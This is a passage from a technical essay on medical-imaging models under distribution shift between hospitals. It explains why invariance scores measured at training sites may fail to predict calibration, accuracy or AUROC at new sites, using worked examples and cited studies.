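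A short calculation gives the size of the calibration error. Suppose a model is well calibrated at a site with 30% prevalence and gives a patient there a 50% risk. A patient with the same features then attends a site with 5% prevalence. Within each diagnosis, the model's features have the same distribution at both sites.

1. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of disease at the first site are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429.
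2. A 50% risk means odds of 0.50/0.50 = 1, so the image has multiplied the odds by 1/0.429 = 2.33. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, p(z | disease)/p(z | no disease). Invariance within each diagnosis makes it the same at both sites.
3. At the second site the odds before the image are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526.
4. After the image they are 0.0526 × 2.33 = 0.123, which is a probability of 0.123/1.123, or about 11%.

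The model still reports 50%. A patient at the second site has a true risk of 50% only when the model reports 89%. No score from the training sites can predict this error, because the 5% is a fact about the new hospital.

The error is easy to correct if the hospital knows its own prevalence. The correction subtracts 2.1 from the log-odds of every prediction. Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, can't do this because it only divides the log-odds by a constant. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% whatever the constant.

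Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested corrections for prevalence shift on 30 medical image tasks. They calibrated models on development data, then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Miscalibration grew with the mismatch, and temperature scaling was not enough to fix it. Recalibration that used the new prevalences and could also shift the predictions kept miscalibration close to zero. On two-class tasks, it cut the error rate by an average of 25%. Cut-offs tuned on the development data were no longer the best, although AUROC remained a reliable estimate. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

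Godau and colleagues created the shift by resampling, so the appearance of each disease couldn't change. Between real hospitals, it can. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in about one in three of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each point of added prevalence. At that rate, the 25 points in the example above would change specificity by 2.5 to 12.5 points. Where a disease is more common, the patients often differ in other ways too.

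### Case mix and severity

A specialist clinic sees different patients from a general practice, so combinations of characteristics occur at different rates. When a model predicts an effect from its causes, such as heart attack from age and cholesterol, neither kind of equal feature distribution holds across the two places. The best classifier stays the same and calibration holds, provided that the model captures the characteristics that matter and patients with the same characteristics run the same risk in both places.

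van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proved that the two directions of prediction respond in opposite ways. A diagnostic model that infers disease from its effects keeps its AUROC when prevalence changes but generally loses calibration. A prognostic model that works from causes keeps perfect calibration when the mix of patients changes, but its AUROC generally moves. Ranking patients is harder at a clinic where nearly everyone has a middling risk.

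He tested half of this on a published review of cardiovascular models, which covered 1,170 external validations of 342 models. The relative change in AUROC had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but only 16 validations were of diagnostic models, and he couldn't test the other half because the review had no calibration figures. Many real models also use both causes and effects of the disease as predictors.

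Van Amsterdam argues that if AUROC and calibration are both stable across the training hospitals, the hospitals were probably too alike to test the model. He would be more reassured by a diagnostic model with stable AUROC and unstable calibration. His argument is right about patient mix, but hospitals with similar patients and different scanners would still test whether the scanner affects the model's predictions.

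Patients with the same diagnosis can also be more ill at one hospital than at another, which may change the likelihood ratio itself. In an example from *The spectrum effect*, a positive exercise test for coronary artery disease multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 among patients with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 among those with higher pressure. The prevalence correction assumes that this multiplier is fixed, so it would give the wrong answer at a hospital with more hypertensive patients. Severity also affects the share of cases a test catches, as *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out.

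Castro and colleagues call a change in how a disease shows itself "manifestation shift". They see no way to correct it without strong assumptions about the change, and it can break all five conditions. Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine*, describe a related problem that a mix of ages can cause. Ageing and Alzheimer's disease both shrink the brain, so a model that relies on shrinkage may miss the disease in younger adults and wrongly detect it in healthy older ones. If the training hospitals all had patients of similar ages, this model could score well on every kind of invariance.

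Differences can be large even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% in intensive care. Significance depends on the number of patients, so sample size may explain part of this gap. Machine learning models performed more consistently across departments than fixed-rule scores, but only blood lactate was associated with sepsis in all nine departments. A score that compares whole hospitals could therefore look better or worse at a hospital with a larger intensive care unit.

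### Label definitions and annotation habits

Two hospitals can label the same image differently, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. A finished model computes the same features regardless of the labels, so if the feature distributions are equal across hospitals, they stay equal, and the hospital can't be decoded from the features. Any relationship between the features and the labeled diagnosis can still change, and a test of site decodability won't detect it.

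Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that labels are the main obstacle to generalization for chest X-rays. They trained models on four large public collections totalling over 200,000 X-rays, and tested each model on the collections it hadn't been trained on. To rule out miscalibration, they reset the cut-off on each test set. Models for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs transferred well. Models for "infiltration", a loose term for cloudy areas in the lung, transferred worst, and their predictions were inverted between two of the collections.

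Cohen and colleagues reason that if only the images changed, performance would not hold up on over half of the findings while varying so much on the rest. They conclude that the meaning of the labels must differ as well. This does not necessarily follow, because a change of equipment may affect a large, obvious finding, such as an enlarged heart, less than a faint one. Their evidence from relabelled images is stronger because the image stays the same. When other readers relabelled NIH images, their labels agreed poorly with the originals, with an F1 as low as 10% for pneumonia. Even three readers working on the same project disagreed about cloudy areas in 10% of images.

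Sepsis is a similar case outside imaging. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluated one model in one American health system. The model's discrimination, precision and warning time all varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

Scores that use the diagnosis, such as calibration at each site, can show that the training hospitals define it differently, but not how a new hospital defines it. If the same software labelled all the training data, these scores may be excellent yet be a poor guide to performance at a hospital where doctors label cases by hand.

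### Care practice

A patient's record depends on what doctors chose to measure. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples early in the morning, so a test ordered at another hour often means that someone was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when a doctor orders a test predicts death, sometimes better than the result does. A model can use the order time in this way wherever the routine is the same. At a hospital that takes its routine samples in the evening, the same time would mean something else, and all five conditions could fail.

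Zhang and Li, whose penalised model for health records did better at a fourth hospital, assume that the record x depends on the patient's physical state z and the hospital's practice c, while the outcome y depends on z alone. If so, a model loses nothing by discarding information about practice. But one outcome they predict is death in hospital, which treatment can prevent. If one hospital treats infections sooner, its patients will die less often than patients who arrive elsewhere with identical measurements, so features can match perfectly across hospitals while risks differ.

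Zhang and Li describe the method as making the features independent of the hospital within each outcome. But the site classifier in their training objective receives only the features, so training pushes towards the same overall feature distribution at every hospital. When deaths are more common at one hospital than another, no feature that is informative about death can meet both conditions.

Scores measured across the training hospitals may capture differences in those hospitals' testing habits, but they don't show how the new hospital tests and treats its patients. The new hospital's staff can determine that more easily than the developer can.

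### Referral and patient selection

Hospitals don't see a random sample of patients, and Castro and colleagues show that the effect depends on how patients are selected. If a hospital selects patients only by what is visible in the image, the risk of disease for a given image stays the same. If it selects them only by diagnosis, the result is a prevalence shift. Selection on both can create associations that don't exist in the wider population. For example, if a referral centre accepts only patients with an alarming scan or a confirmed diagnosis, every patient there with a normal-looking scan has the disease.

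*CIV-DG* (Bai, Su and Nie, 2026) treats referral as a confounder, a common cause that links the hospital to the diagnosis. Large referral hospitals receive more complex cases, so a model can learn to treat traces of their scanners as signs of disease. The method compares patients of the same sex and similar age, and penalises prediction errors that vary by hospital within these groups. On chest X-rays from three sources, each held out in turn, its AUROC averaged 0.842, compared with 0.801 for standard pooled training.

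The method assumes that the hospital influences the label only through the image, which conflicts with the evidence from Cohen and colleagues on labelling habits. It also assumes that, among patients of the same age and sex, the choice of hospital is unrelated to unmeasured severity. But referral hospitals receive sicker patients of every age, which is the problem Bai and colleagues set out to solve. A control labelled "Random Z", where Z stands for the hospital, reached 0.825, so more than half of the gain apparently did not depend on real hospital information. In their other test, on Camelyon17, the patient groups were synthetic. The paper makes a good case that referral can mislead a model, but it does not measure how often this happens.

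### The conditions compared

The table covers one difference at a time, assuming that the features carry some information about the disease. "Same risk" refers to both the IRM condition and calibration at every site.

| What differs at the new site | Equal feature distributions | Equal within each diagnosis | Same risk for same features | Equal average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner or stain, ignored by the features | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
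| Scanner or stain, registered by the features | Breaks | Usually breaks | Usually breaks | Usually breaks |
| Prevalence alone | Breaks | Holds | Breaks | Usually breaks |
| Patient mix, with the same risk for each type of patient | Breaks | Usually breaks | Holds if patient types overlap | Usually breaks |
| Severity or appearance of the disease | Usually breaks | Breaks | Usually breaks | Usually breaks |
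| Label definition | Holds | Usually breaks | Breaks | Usually breaks |
| Testing habits, registered by the features | Breaks | Usually breaks | Usually breaks | Usually breaks |
| Treatment that changes the outcome | Holds if features predate treatment | Usually breaks | Breaks | Usually breaks |
| Referral by both image and diagnosis | Usually breaks | Usually breaks | Usually breaks | Usually breaks |

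None of the invariances in the table's columns survives every difference between hospitals. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) proved more generally, in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, that no single, fixed invariance constraint is right for every shift. They also showed that when the patient mix differs by hospital, for instance because more women attend one of them, it is wrong to require features to have the same distribution at every hospital, whether overall or within each diagnosis.

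Kaur and colleagues ran experiments on images of digits whose colour and rotation changed between sites. IRM reached 50.0% accuracy when only the colour changed, 61.2% when only the rotation changed, and 39.6% when both did. A method that chose its constraints according to how each attribute related to the label reached 54.1% when both changed. The researchers had to supply that relation, because in general the data alone don't reveal it.

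### Several differences at once

Hospitals usually differ in more than one way. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 American cases and tested on 1,843 from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points in the American data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

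To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal diagram and tested each part separately. For each variable, they reweighted the patients so that its causes matched across the two countries, then checked whether the variable still differed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40. Three conditions differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex, and the images differed even after adjusting for condition, age and sex. They call this a compound shift, and none of the assumptions that would have preserved the model's fairness held.

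Schrouff and colleagues' second example comes from a single medical centre in Boston. They trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it in cardiac units. The two groups of patients differed in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments, but the accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. The adjustment was across age groups rather than hospitals, but the result suggests that any invariance a developer imposes on the training population may not hold in a new one.

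This kind of variation also appears in widely used products. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays at four large American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the same model. Differences in patients, testing habits and treatment could all contribute to that range, but it isn't possible to tell from the range alone how much each one did.

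The evidence doesn't support ranking these differences by importance across medicine. Scanner effects are well documented and sometimes severe. For chest X-rays, labelling seems at least as important. The studies of skin disease and intensive care found several differences together, and a hospital is probably safest expecting the same.

### What a hospital would have to check

The argument from invariance needs four assumptions about the new hospital. Its staff can check some of them without testing the model.

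1. **The label means the same thing.** The hospital can compare its written definition of the disease with the developer's. Its doctors can also relabel a sample of the training cases without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with those labels should be about as good as their agreement with one another.

2. **The hospital differs only in ways that varied among the training hospitals.** This requires a list from the developer of each training site's scanners, stains, testing routines, referral rules and prevalence. If every training site used the same make of scanner, a good score is no evidence about a different make.

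3. **The patient types overlap.** Van Amsterdam's proof that calibration survives a change in patient mix requires every type of patient at the new site to occur in the training data. The hospital can compare age, severity and reason for admission without any new diagnoses, but it should compare them in combination. Young outpatients and elderly intensive care patients don't add up to evidence about young patients in intensive care.

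4. **The relation between disease and features is stable.** For a diagnostic model, patients with the disease must produce the same range of features at the new hospital as at the old ones, and so must patients without it. The hospital then still needs its own prevalence to correct the probabilities. For a forecast, patients with the same features must run the same risk. Differences in severity, treatment or referral are reasons for doubt, but their absence from the paperwork doesn't establish stability. The tests that Schrouff and colleagues used require local cases with known diagnoses, and they warn that such tests are better at exposing problems than at confirming invariance.

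## Why invariance at the training sites may not carry over or may cost accuracy

To infer from a perfect invariance score that a model will perform well at a new hospital, a developer must still assume that the invariance carries over (premise 2) and that an invariant model is accurate (premise 3). Theorists have examined both premises under ideal conditions, usually assuming unlimited patients at every hospital so that the score has no measurement error. Even then, neither premise holds without further assumptions, and most of these cannot be tested with a score from the training hospitals.

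### Three hospitals with one scanner vendor

Suppose three hospitals buy all their X-ray machines from the same vendor. Each has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia. Staff use portable machines for the sickest patients, and this vendor's portable machines leave a faint grain in the images. At every hospital, the grain appears in the X-rays of 180 of the 200 patients with pneumonia and 80 of the 800 without it.

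A model that uses only grain predicts a 69% risk of pneumonia for patients whose images have it and a 3% risk for the rest. All five kinds of invariance hold exactly, because grain is equally common at the three hospitals, both overall and within each diagnosis, and indicates the same risk at each. The model is wrong for 10% of patients at each hospital, its predicted risks match the observed rates, and its AUROC is 0.90. A model that relied on lung shadows, which appear in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, would have the same perfect invariance scores but an AUROC of only 0.80, so standard training and training for invariance would both favour grain.

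A fourth hospital has similar patients but uses another vendor, whose machines leave no grain. The model gives everyone there a 3% risk, although 20% have pneumonia. Its AUROC is 0.5, and it misses every case. Training on thirty hospitals with the first vendor's machines would have been no better than training on three, because the grain would have had the same relationship to pneumonia at all thirty.

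Hospitals in real datasets can also share equipment. Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from five Dutch centres, contains slides from only three types of scanner. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at one centre scanned the slides from three of the five centres on the same model of scanner. Training data from those three centres would vary in staining but not in scanner model.

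*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM on text, states the assumption that the method works only if shortcuts vary across the training environments. Its experiments therefore use training sets designed so that the strength of each shortcut varies. Developers who collect data from hospitals cannot control how much the shortcuts vary.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned this assumption into a definition. They take a feature's distribution within one diagnosis and measure the largest difference between any two sites, which they call the feature's variation. A problem is "learnable" if some function s limits how much variation can grow for every sufficiently informative feature:

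variation over all sites ≤ s(variation over the training sites),

where s shrinks to zero as the training variation does. The grain has zero variation across the three training hospitals. When the fourth is included, its variation is 0.9, because the share of pneumonia patients with grain falls from 90% to none. No function s allows that, so the problem is unlearnable. In an example from Ye and colleagues, every picture of one class has a red background during training and a blue one afterwards, and the training data cannot show whether the task is about the object or the colour.

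If s does exist, Ye and colleagues prove that the loss at the worst new site exceeds the loss at the worst training site by at most a constant times

s(variation)<sup>α²/(α+d)²</sup>,

where d is the number of features and α describes how smooth their distributions are. With ten features and α = 1, the exponent is 1/121, so even if s(variation) is as small as 0.01, the expression is 0.96. A larger α helps, but the constant depends on α too. The bound supports premise 2 in principle, since perfect invariance at the training sites then implies no extra loss elsewhere. But it gets there by assuming that s exists, which is close to assuming the premise, and nobody can check that with data from the training hospitals alone.

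### How many training hospitals would be enough

More hospitals should help if they differ from one another, because a shortcut is then more likely to behave differently at one of them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) give the best-known result on how many hospitals are needed. They assume that every site has the same disease prevalence and unlimited data. Each patient has some features whose relation to the disease is the same at every site, and d<sub>e</sub> shortcut features whose averages and spread differ by site. Within each diagnosis, all of these features are normally distributed. The image is a function of the features, and this function is linear in the main theorem.

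Under these assumptions, IRM finds the right model if the number of training sites E is greater than d<sub>e</sub>, apart from unlucky coincidences. If E is at most d<sub>e</sub> and the sites' shortcut averages are linearly independent, there is a model that uses shortcuts but still meets IRM's condition perfectly. IRM selects this model because it makes fewer errors at the training sites than the best model that doesn't use shortcuts. The theorem is about a training method, but it also applies to the score, because this model scores perfectly despite using shortcuts.

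For example, suppose the brightness and sharpness of an image are both shortcuts, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each diagnosis. At hospital A, brightness averages +1 in patients with the disease and −1 in patients without it, while sharpness averages 0 in both groups. At hospital B, the two shortcuts swap averages. Each shortcut on its own is unstable, because it predicts the disease at only one of the hospitals. But their sum averages +1 in patients with the disease and −1 in patients without it at both hospitals, with the same spread. A model that uses the sum passes every invariance test and has an AUROC of 0.84. At hospital C, brightness averages −1 in patients with the disease and +1 in patients without it, while sharpness averages 0 in both groups, so the model's AUROC falls to 0.16.

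Adding C to the training data would show that the sum varies between hospitals, and no other combination of the two shortcuts behaves the same way at all three. Three sites are therefore enough for two shortcuts, as the theorem predicts. However, a third hospital where brightness and sharpness both average +0.5 with the disease and −0.5 without it would not have helped, because the sum would still average +1 and −1. The theorem excludes such cases as coincidences, but they could easily occur among hospitals that share vendors and protocols.

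Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few sites, a model that uses only shortcuts can meet IRM's condition and beat the best shortcut-free model at any site where its combination of shortcuts predicts the disease more strongly than the stable features do. Their results extend to V-REx, which equalises error across sites. The reweighted version by Wong and colleagues also needs more sites than shortcut dimensions, and the proof covers only linear regression.

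The linear assumption is unrealistic for images, and the problem is worse without it. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores shortcuts for nearly all patients who resemble those at some training site and uses them for everyone else. With 100 shortcut dimensions, such a model can match the ideal invariant one on all but about four in a million training patients, so its IRM penalty is nearly zero. With five training sites, it behaves like a model trained the standard way on pooled data for about 95% of patients at a new site whose shortcut average is far enough from every training site's average. The required distance is about 3.4 times a typical patient's distance from their own site's average. If the association between shortcuts and labels is also strongly reversed at the new site, the model can be wrong for more than 90% of patients.

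This proves only that such a model exists, and ordinary training may never find it. Still, it shows that a model can score nearly perfectly and behave in almost any way on patients unlike those used to compute the score. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training sites covered the full range of shortcuts, standard pooled training could be expected to do just as well.

Kamath and colleagues reached a more favourable result under different assumptions. In their example with two yes-or-no features, one stable and one a shortcut, any two different training sites are enough to identify every predictor that meets IRM's full condition. But IRMv1, the practical penalty, still selects the wrong predictor if the shortcut disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time at every site, however many sites the developer adds.

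They then asked when invariance carries over in general. Suppose a few numbers, such as a scanner setting, determine everything about a site. If the site's data only change continuously with those numbers, even infinitely many training sites may not be enough, because the data can start to behave differently just outside the range those sites cover. If the dependence is analytic, meaning that its behaviour over any small range fixes it everywhere, and only finitely many different inputs are possible, almost any two training sites are enough. With finitely many inputs, there are only finitely many ways to group patients, so a shortcut is very unlikely to look stable by accident. With continuous features, training can adjust a model's weights until shortcuts cancel, as brightness and sharpness did, and the proof needs a whole continuous range of training sites. A switch from one vendor to another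 is also more like a jump than an analytic change.

Exact invariance is also fragile in real data. In another example, Kamath and colleagues took three sites where both the full IRM condition and its practical form lead to an invariant predictor. They then changed how often the features disagree with the label, by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. After this change, the only available predictor that met the practical condition exactly was one that gives every patient the same answer. Developers must therefore accept invariance scores that are good but not perfect, and shortcuts that vary only a little between sites will also get good scores.

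Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, gave the most encouraging result on how many training sites are needed. They kept the linear model with normally distributed features and unlimited data, but assumed that independent random noise at each site affects how the shortcuts vary together. Their method divides the training sites into groups and uses a new group in each round. It finds the largest set of feature combinations that vary in the same way within each diagnosis across the group's sites, and discards the rest. Shortcuts that happen to cancel out in one group are unlikely to do so in the next, so with high probability only the stable features remain after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of shortcut dimensions.

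Logarithmic growth can still require a fair number of hospitals. If there were 1,000 shortcut dimensions, and each round halved them using only two hospitals, the method would need about ten rounds and 20 hospitals. The theorem's actual constants are unknown. Its noise assumption also excludes hospitals that share a vendor, because hospitals with identical machines don't vary independently. Only this method has the advantage. Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that IRM and standard pooled training can still fail unless sites outnumber shortcut dimensions. They also show that, with too few sites, any linear model above a certain accuracy at every training site must be relying on the shortcuts, and so does no better than guessing at sites where the shortcuts reverse.

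*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) examines whether good results at the training hospitals guarantee a minimum level of performance at new ones. It considers models that may return several possible diagnoses, and assumes that the training and future sites are random draws from the same population. With two or more features and no restriction on how sites differ, no number of training sites gives a guarantee that covers all linear models. A guarantee becomes possible if the features are normally distributed within each diagnosis and their pattern of variation differs between sites only in scale. Even then, with two diagnoses and ten features, it takes on the order of 5,500 training sites, times an unknown constant, to ensure with 95% confidence that at most 10% of new sites fall below the required level. The number is so large because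 the guarantee covers every linear model the developer might have picked, including one that looked good at the training sites by luck.

| Result | Training sites needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, linear case | More than the number of shortcut dimensions | Normal features, equal prevalence, unlimited patients |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, non-linear case | Enough to cover the shortcuts at future sites | The same, but any reversible relation between features and image |
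| Kamath and colleagues | Almost any two | Finitely many inputs, analytic differences between sites, the full IRM condition |
| Chen and colleagues | Proportional to the logarithm of the shortcut dimensions | Linear case with independent random variation at each site, and their own method |
| Tsibulsky and colleagues | Thousands for ten features | Randomly drawn sites, normal features, linear models |

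Medical imaging datasets typically have three to five sites. Camelyon17 has five, so holding one out leaves at most four for training. The chest X-ray studies by Zech and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues each used three sources. By the linear count, four training sites can rule out at most three shortcut dimensions, and the effective number of sites is smaller if several hospitals share a vendor. Nobody knows how many shortcut dimensions an X-ray has. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from many separate regions of an image, which suggests more than three, although many of those regions may carry the same signal.

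These theorems establish what a perfect score can rule out, but they don't show how often trained models rely on the misleading combinations that such a score can't rule out. Training does push models towards these combinations, however, because they reduce error at the training sites.

### What a stable model gives up

Even if the invariance carries over, the model may be less accurate than one that uses unstable features. Kamath and colleagues discuss a version of the coloured digits in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time at every site, while colour disagrees with it 10% of the time at one training site and 20% at the other. A model that follows shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. Standard pooled training produces a model that in effect follows colour, so it is right 90% and 80% of the time at the training sites, but only 10% of the time at a site where colour disagrees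 with the label 90% of the time.

The invariant model is therefore 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the colour-based model at new sites that resemble the training ones, and 65 points more accurate at the site where colour reverses. The two models are equally accurate where colour disagrees with the label 25% of the time. Which model is better depends on the new site, but the invariance score is the same whichever site that is, because it is measured only at the training sites.

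Unstable features can also contain medical information. Signs that an image came from a portable X-ray machine are evidence that the patient is very ill, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the hospital uses these machines. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes relearning such features at each new site instead of discarding them. A model based on stable features first makes provisional diagnoses at the new site. A second model then uses these diagnoses, correcting for their errors, to learn what the unstable features mean there. This requires no true labels from the new site, but the stable and unstable features must be independent of each other among patients with the same diagnosis. That condition would fail if, among patients with pneumonia, severe cases were more likely to have both a large shadow and a portable X-ray.

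There may also be more than one invariant model. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of sites where two predictors both meet IRM's condition at every site. The first has a loss of 0.47 at every site, while the second's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second predictor's loss is low at all the training sites, IRM selects it, even though its worst-case loss is higher. The difference is small here, but the example shows that a model can meet the condition at every hospital, seen and unseen, and still be the wrong choice.

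### The error that no invariance score measures

The usual theoretical justification for matching features across sites is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. With unlimited data, it has three terms:

error at the new site ≤ error at the training site + ½ d + λ.

The distance d is twice the largest change, between the two sites, in how often any two models of the chosen type disagree with each other. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled images with a site classifier. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single model of that type can achieve at the two sites:

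λ = min<sub>h</sub> [error of h at the training site + error of h at the new site].

Computing λ requires labelled patients from the new site, and no invariance score measures it. If λ is large, no model of the type being considered works well at both sites, so a model that fits the training site must perform poorly at the new one. Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small where adaptation makes sense, such as in spam filtering, where users largely agree about what is spam. Hospitals that define pneumonia differently agree less, so λ may be larger for them.

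The distance in the bound is also between the training site and the new site, whereas a score from the training hospitals compares those hospitals with one another. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) extends the bound to unseen sites, where it depends on the distance from the new site to the nearest mixture of training sites. In the shared-vendor example, every mixture of the three training hospitals has grain in 26% of images. The fourth hospital has no grain, so the gap stays at 26 points even though the distances among the training hospitals are all zero.

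With realistic amounts of data, the bound is too loose to forecast performance. Its full version includes a term for sampling error, which alone is about 4 for a linear classifier on 512 features, with 10,000 unlabelled patients from each site and 95% confidence. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not constrain it. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 30 million patients per site. Chen and colleagues likewise call bounds of this type vacuous in modern settings. The bound is useful for showing what could go wrong, and especially that a small distance is not enough.

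### Matched features that still fail

Poor accuracy at the training sites can reveal that a model's features have collapsed. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which this warning sign is absent. At one site, a single measurement lies between −1 and 0, and patients above −½ are ill. At another, it lies between 1 and 2, and patients below 1½ are ill. A model that diagnoses disease between −½ and 1½ is right for every patient at both sites.

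To make the features match, a developer could add 1 to the measurement at one site and subtract 1 at the other. The values at both sites are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they no longer reveal which site a patient came from. But ill patients are in the upper half of that range at the first site and the lower half at the second. Any prediction based on a given value is therefore right at one site and wrong at the other, so a model's error rates at the two sites add up to 100%. A model with no errors at the training site is wrong for every patient at the new one. The adjustment reduces the distance d to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1.

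A developer with labelled data from several training hospitals would notice if two of them had opposite patterns, because no model could fit both. The risk is that the pattern is reversed at an unseen hospital, where the developer has no labels to detect it.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which two models have perfect accuracy at the training site and perfect invariance between sites, but one is wrong for every patient at the new site. Each patient has two measurements between −1 and 1, and is ill if the second is positive. At the training site the two always have opposite signs, so either one identifies every ill patient. At the new site they always have the same sign, so a model that uses the second measurement is still always right, but a model that uses the first is always wrong. Both models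 are invariant because each measurement, taken alone, has the same distribution at both sites. Unlabelled images from the new site would show that the signs now match, but not which measurement identifies illness.

In this example, no patient at the new site resembles any patient at the training site. Johansson and colleagues argue that, when patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at every site, overlap in patient types matters more than equal distributions. They also show that two sites without overlap can have a smaller MMD than two sites with overlap, so choosing the pair with the smaller MMD would mean choosing the harder problem.

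Their explanation applies to any method that discards information. Restricting a model to a particular representation, instead of letting it use the whole image, can only lower d, but it can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. Training for invariance therefore reduces d, which developers can measure, but may increase λ, which they can't. For this reason, *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) includes a term in its own bound for how badly the original input can be reconstructed from the features.

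Discarding age can make the risk associated with a scan finding differ between hospitals when it didn't before. Suppose a finding means a 10% risk at age 40 and a 50% risk at age 80 at every hospital. If the features omit age, the finding means a 30% risk at a hospital where half of the patients with it are 80 and the rest are 40, but a 46% risk where nine in ten are 80. Omitting age makes the hospitals harder to tell apart, but a model that assigns the finding the same risk at both will be miscalibrated for at least one of them.

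### When prevalence differs

A difference in prevalence alone is enough to make perfectly matched features harmful. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. If a developer made the features' overall distribution identical at the two hospitals, any yes-or-no classifier that used those features and the same cut-off at both would have to flag the same share of patients at each, despite the difference in prevalence.

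Call that share q. At each hospital, the share flagged minus the prevalence equals the rate of false alarms minus the rate of missed cases, so the error rate is at least the gap between q and the prevalence. No value of q is close to both 34.2% and 1.2%. The two gaps add up to at least

34.2 − 1.2 = 33 points.

A useless model that calls everyone healthy has error rates of 34.2% and 1.2% at the two hospitals, which add up to 35.4 points. A model with perfect matching can therefore lower that total by at most 2.4 points.

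Partial matching relaxes the limit by a known amount. If the best possible site classifier is right for 60% of patients, with each hospital counting equally, the shares flagged at the two hospitals can differ by at most 20 points. Pneumonia prevalence differs by 33 points, so the two hospitals' error rates must add up to at least 13 points. The predictions of an error-free model would reveal the hospital at least 66.5% of the time, because guessing "Mount Sinai" for every patient with pneumonia and "NIH" for everyone else is right that often. When prevalence differs this much, some site decodability is a consequence of accuracy, and a developer who penalises all of it also penalises correct diagnosis.

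Zhao and colleagues proved a more general bound of this kind, using a distance measure from information theory. For these prevalences and perfectly matched features, their bound gives a minimum of about 8 points, so the elementary calculation gives a tighter bound here. They also trained DANN, which uses an adversarial site classifier, on pairs of digit collections with different mixes of digits. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten passes, then declined while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. The theory predicts this decline if the matching goes too far, although other causes could produce the same curve.

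The limit applies to error at a shared cut-off, but not necessarily to AUROC. If each hospital converted a model's scores to percentiles among its own patients, the scores would have the same distribution everywhere, and each hospital's AUROC would be unchanged. If the model ranked patients well, a 70th-percentile patient would probably have pneumonia at Mount Sinai and almost certainly not at NIH, so each hospital would need its own cut-off. But matching the distributions while keeping AUROC above 0.5 requires features that look different within each diagnosis at the two hospitals. If the features look the same within each diagnosis and their overall distributions also match, they contain no information about the disease, and AUROC is 0.5.

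### The defence from invariance within each diagnosis

Defenders of invariance can reply that developers should match features within each diagnosis rather than match the overall distribution. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this approach and calls methods that match overall distributions "fundamentally flawed" when prevalence differs. Chen and colleagues' favourable result also relies on matching within each diagnosis.

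The 33-point limit does not apply if a model's features have the same distribution within each diagnosis at both hospitals. Suppose such a model catches 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 95% of other patients. It flags 34.1% of patients at Mount Sinai and 6.0% at NIH, close to the prevalence at each. Its error rates are 6.7% and 5.1%, which add up to 11.8 points.

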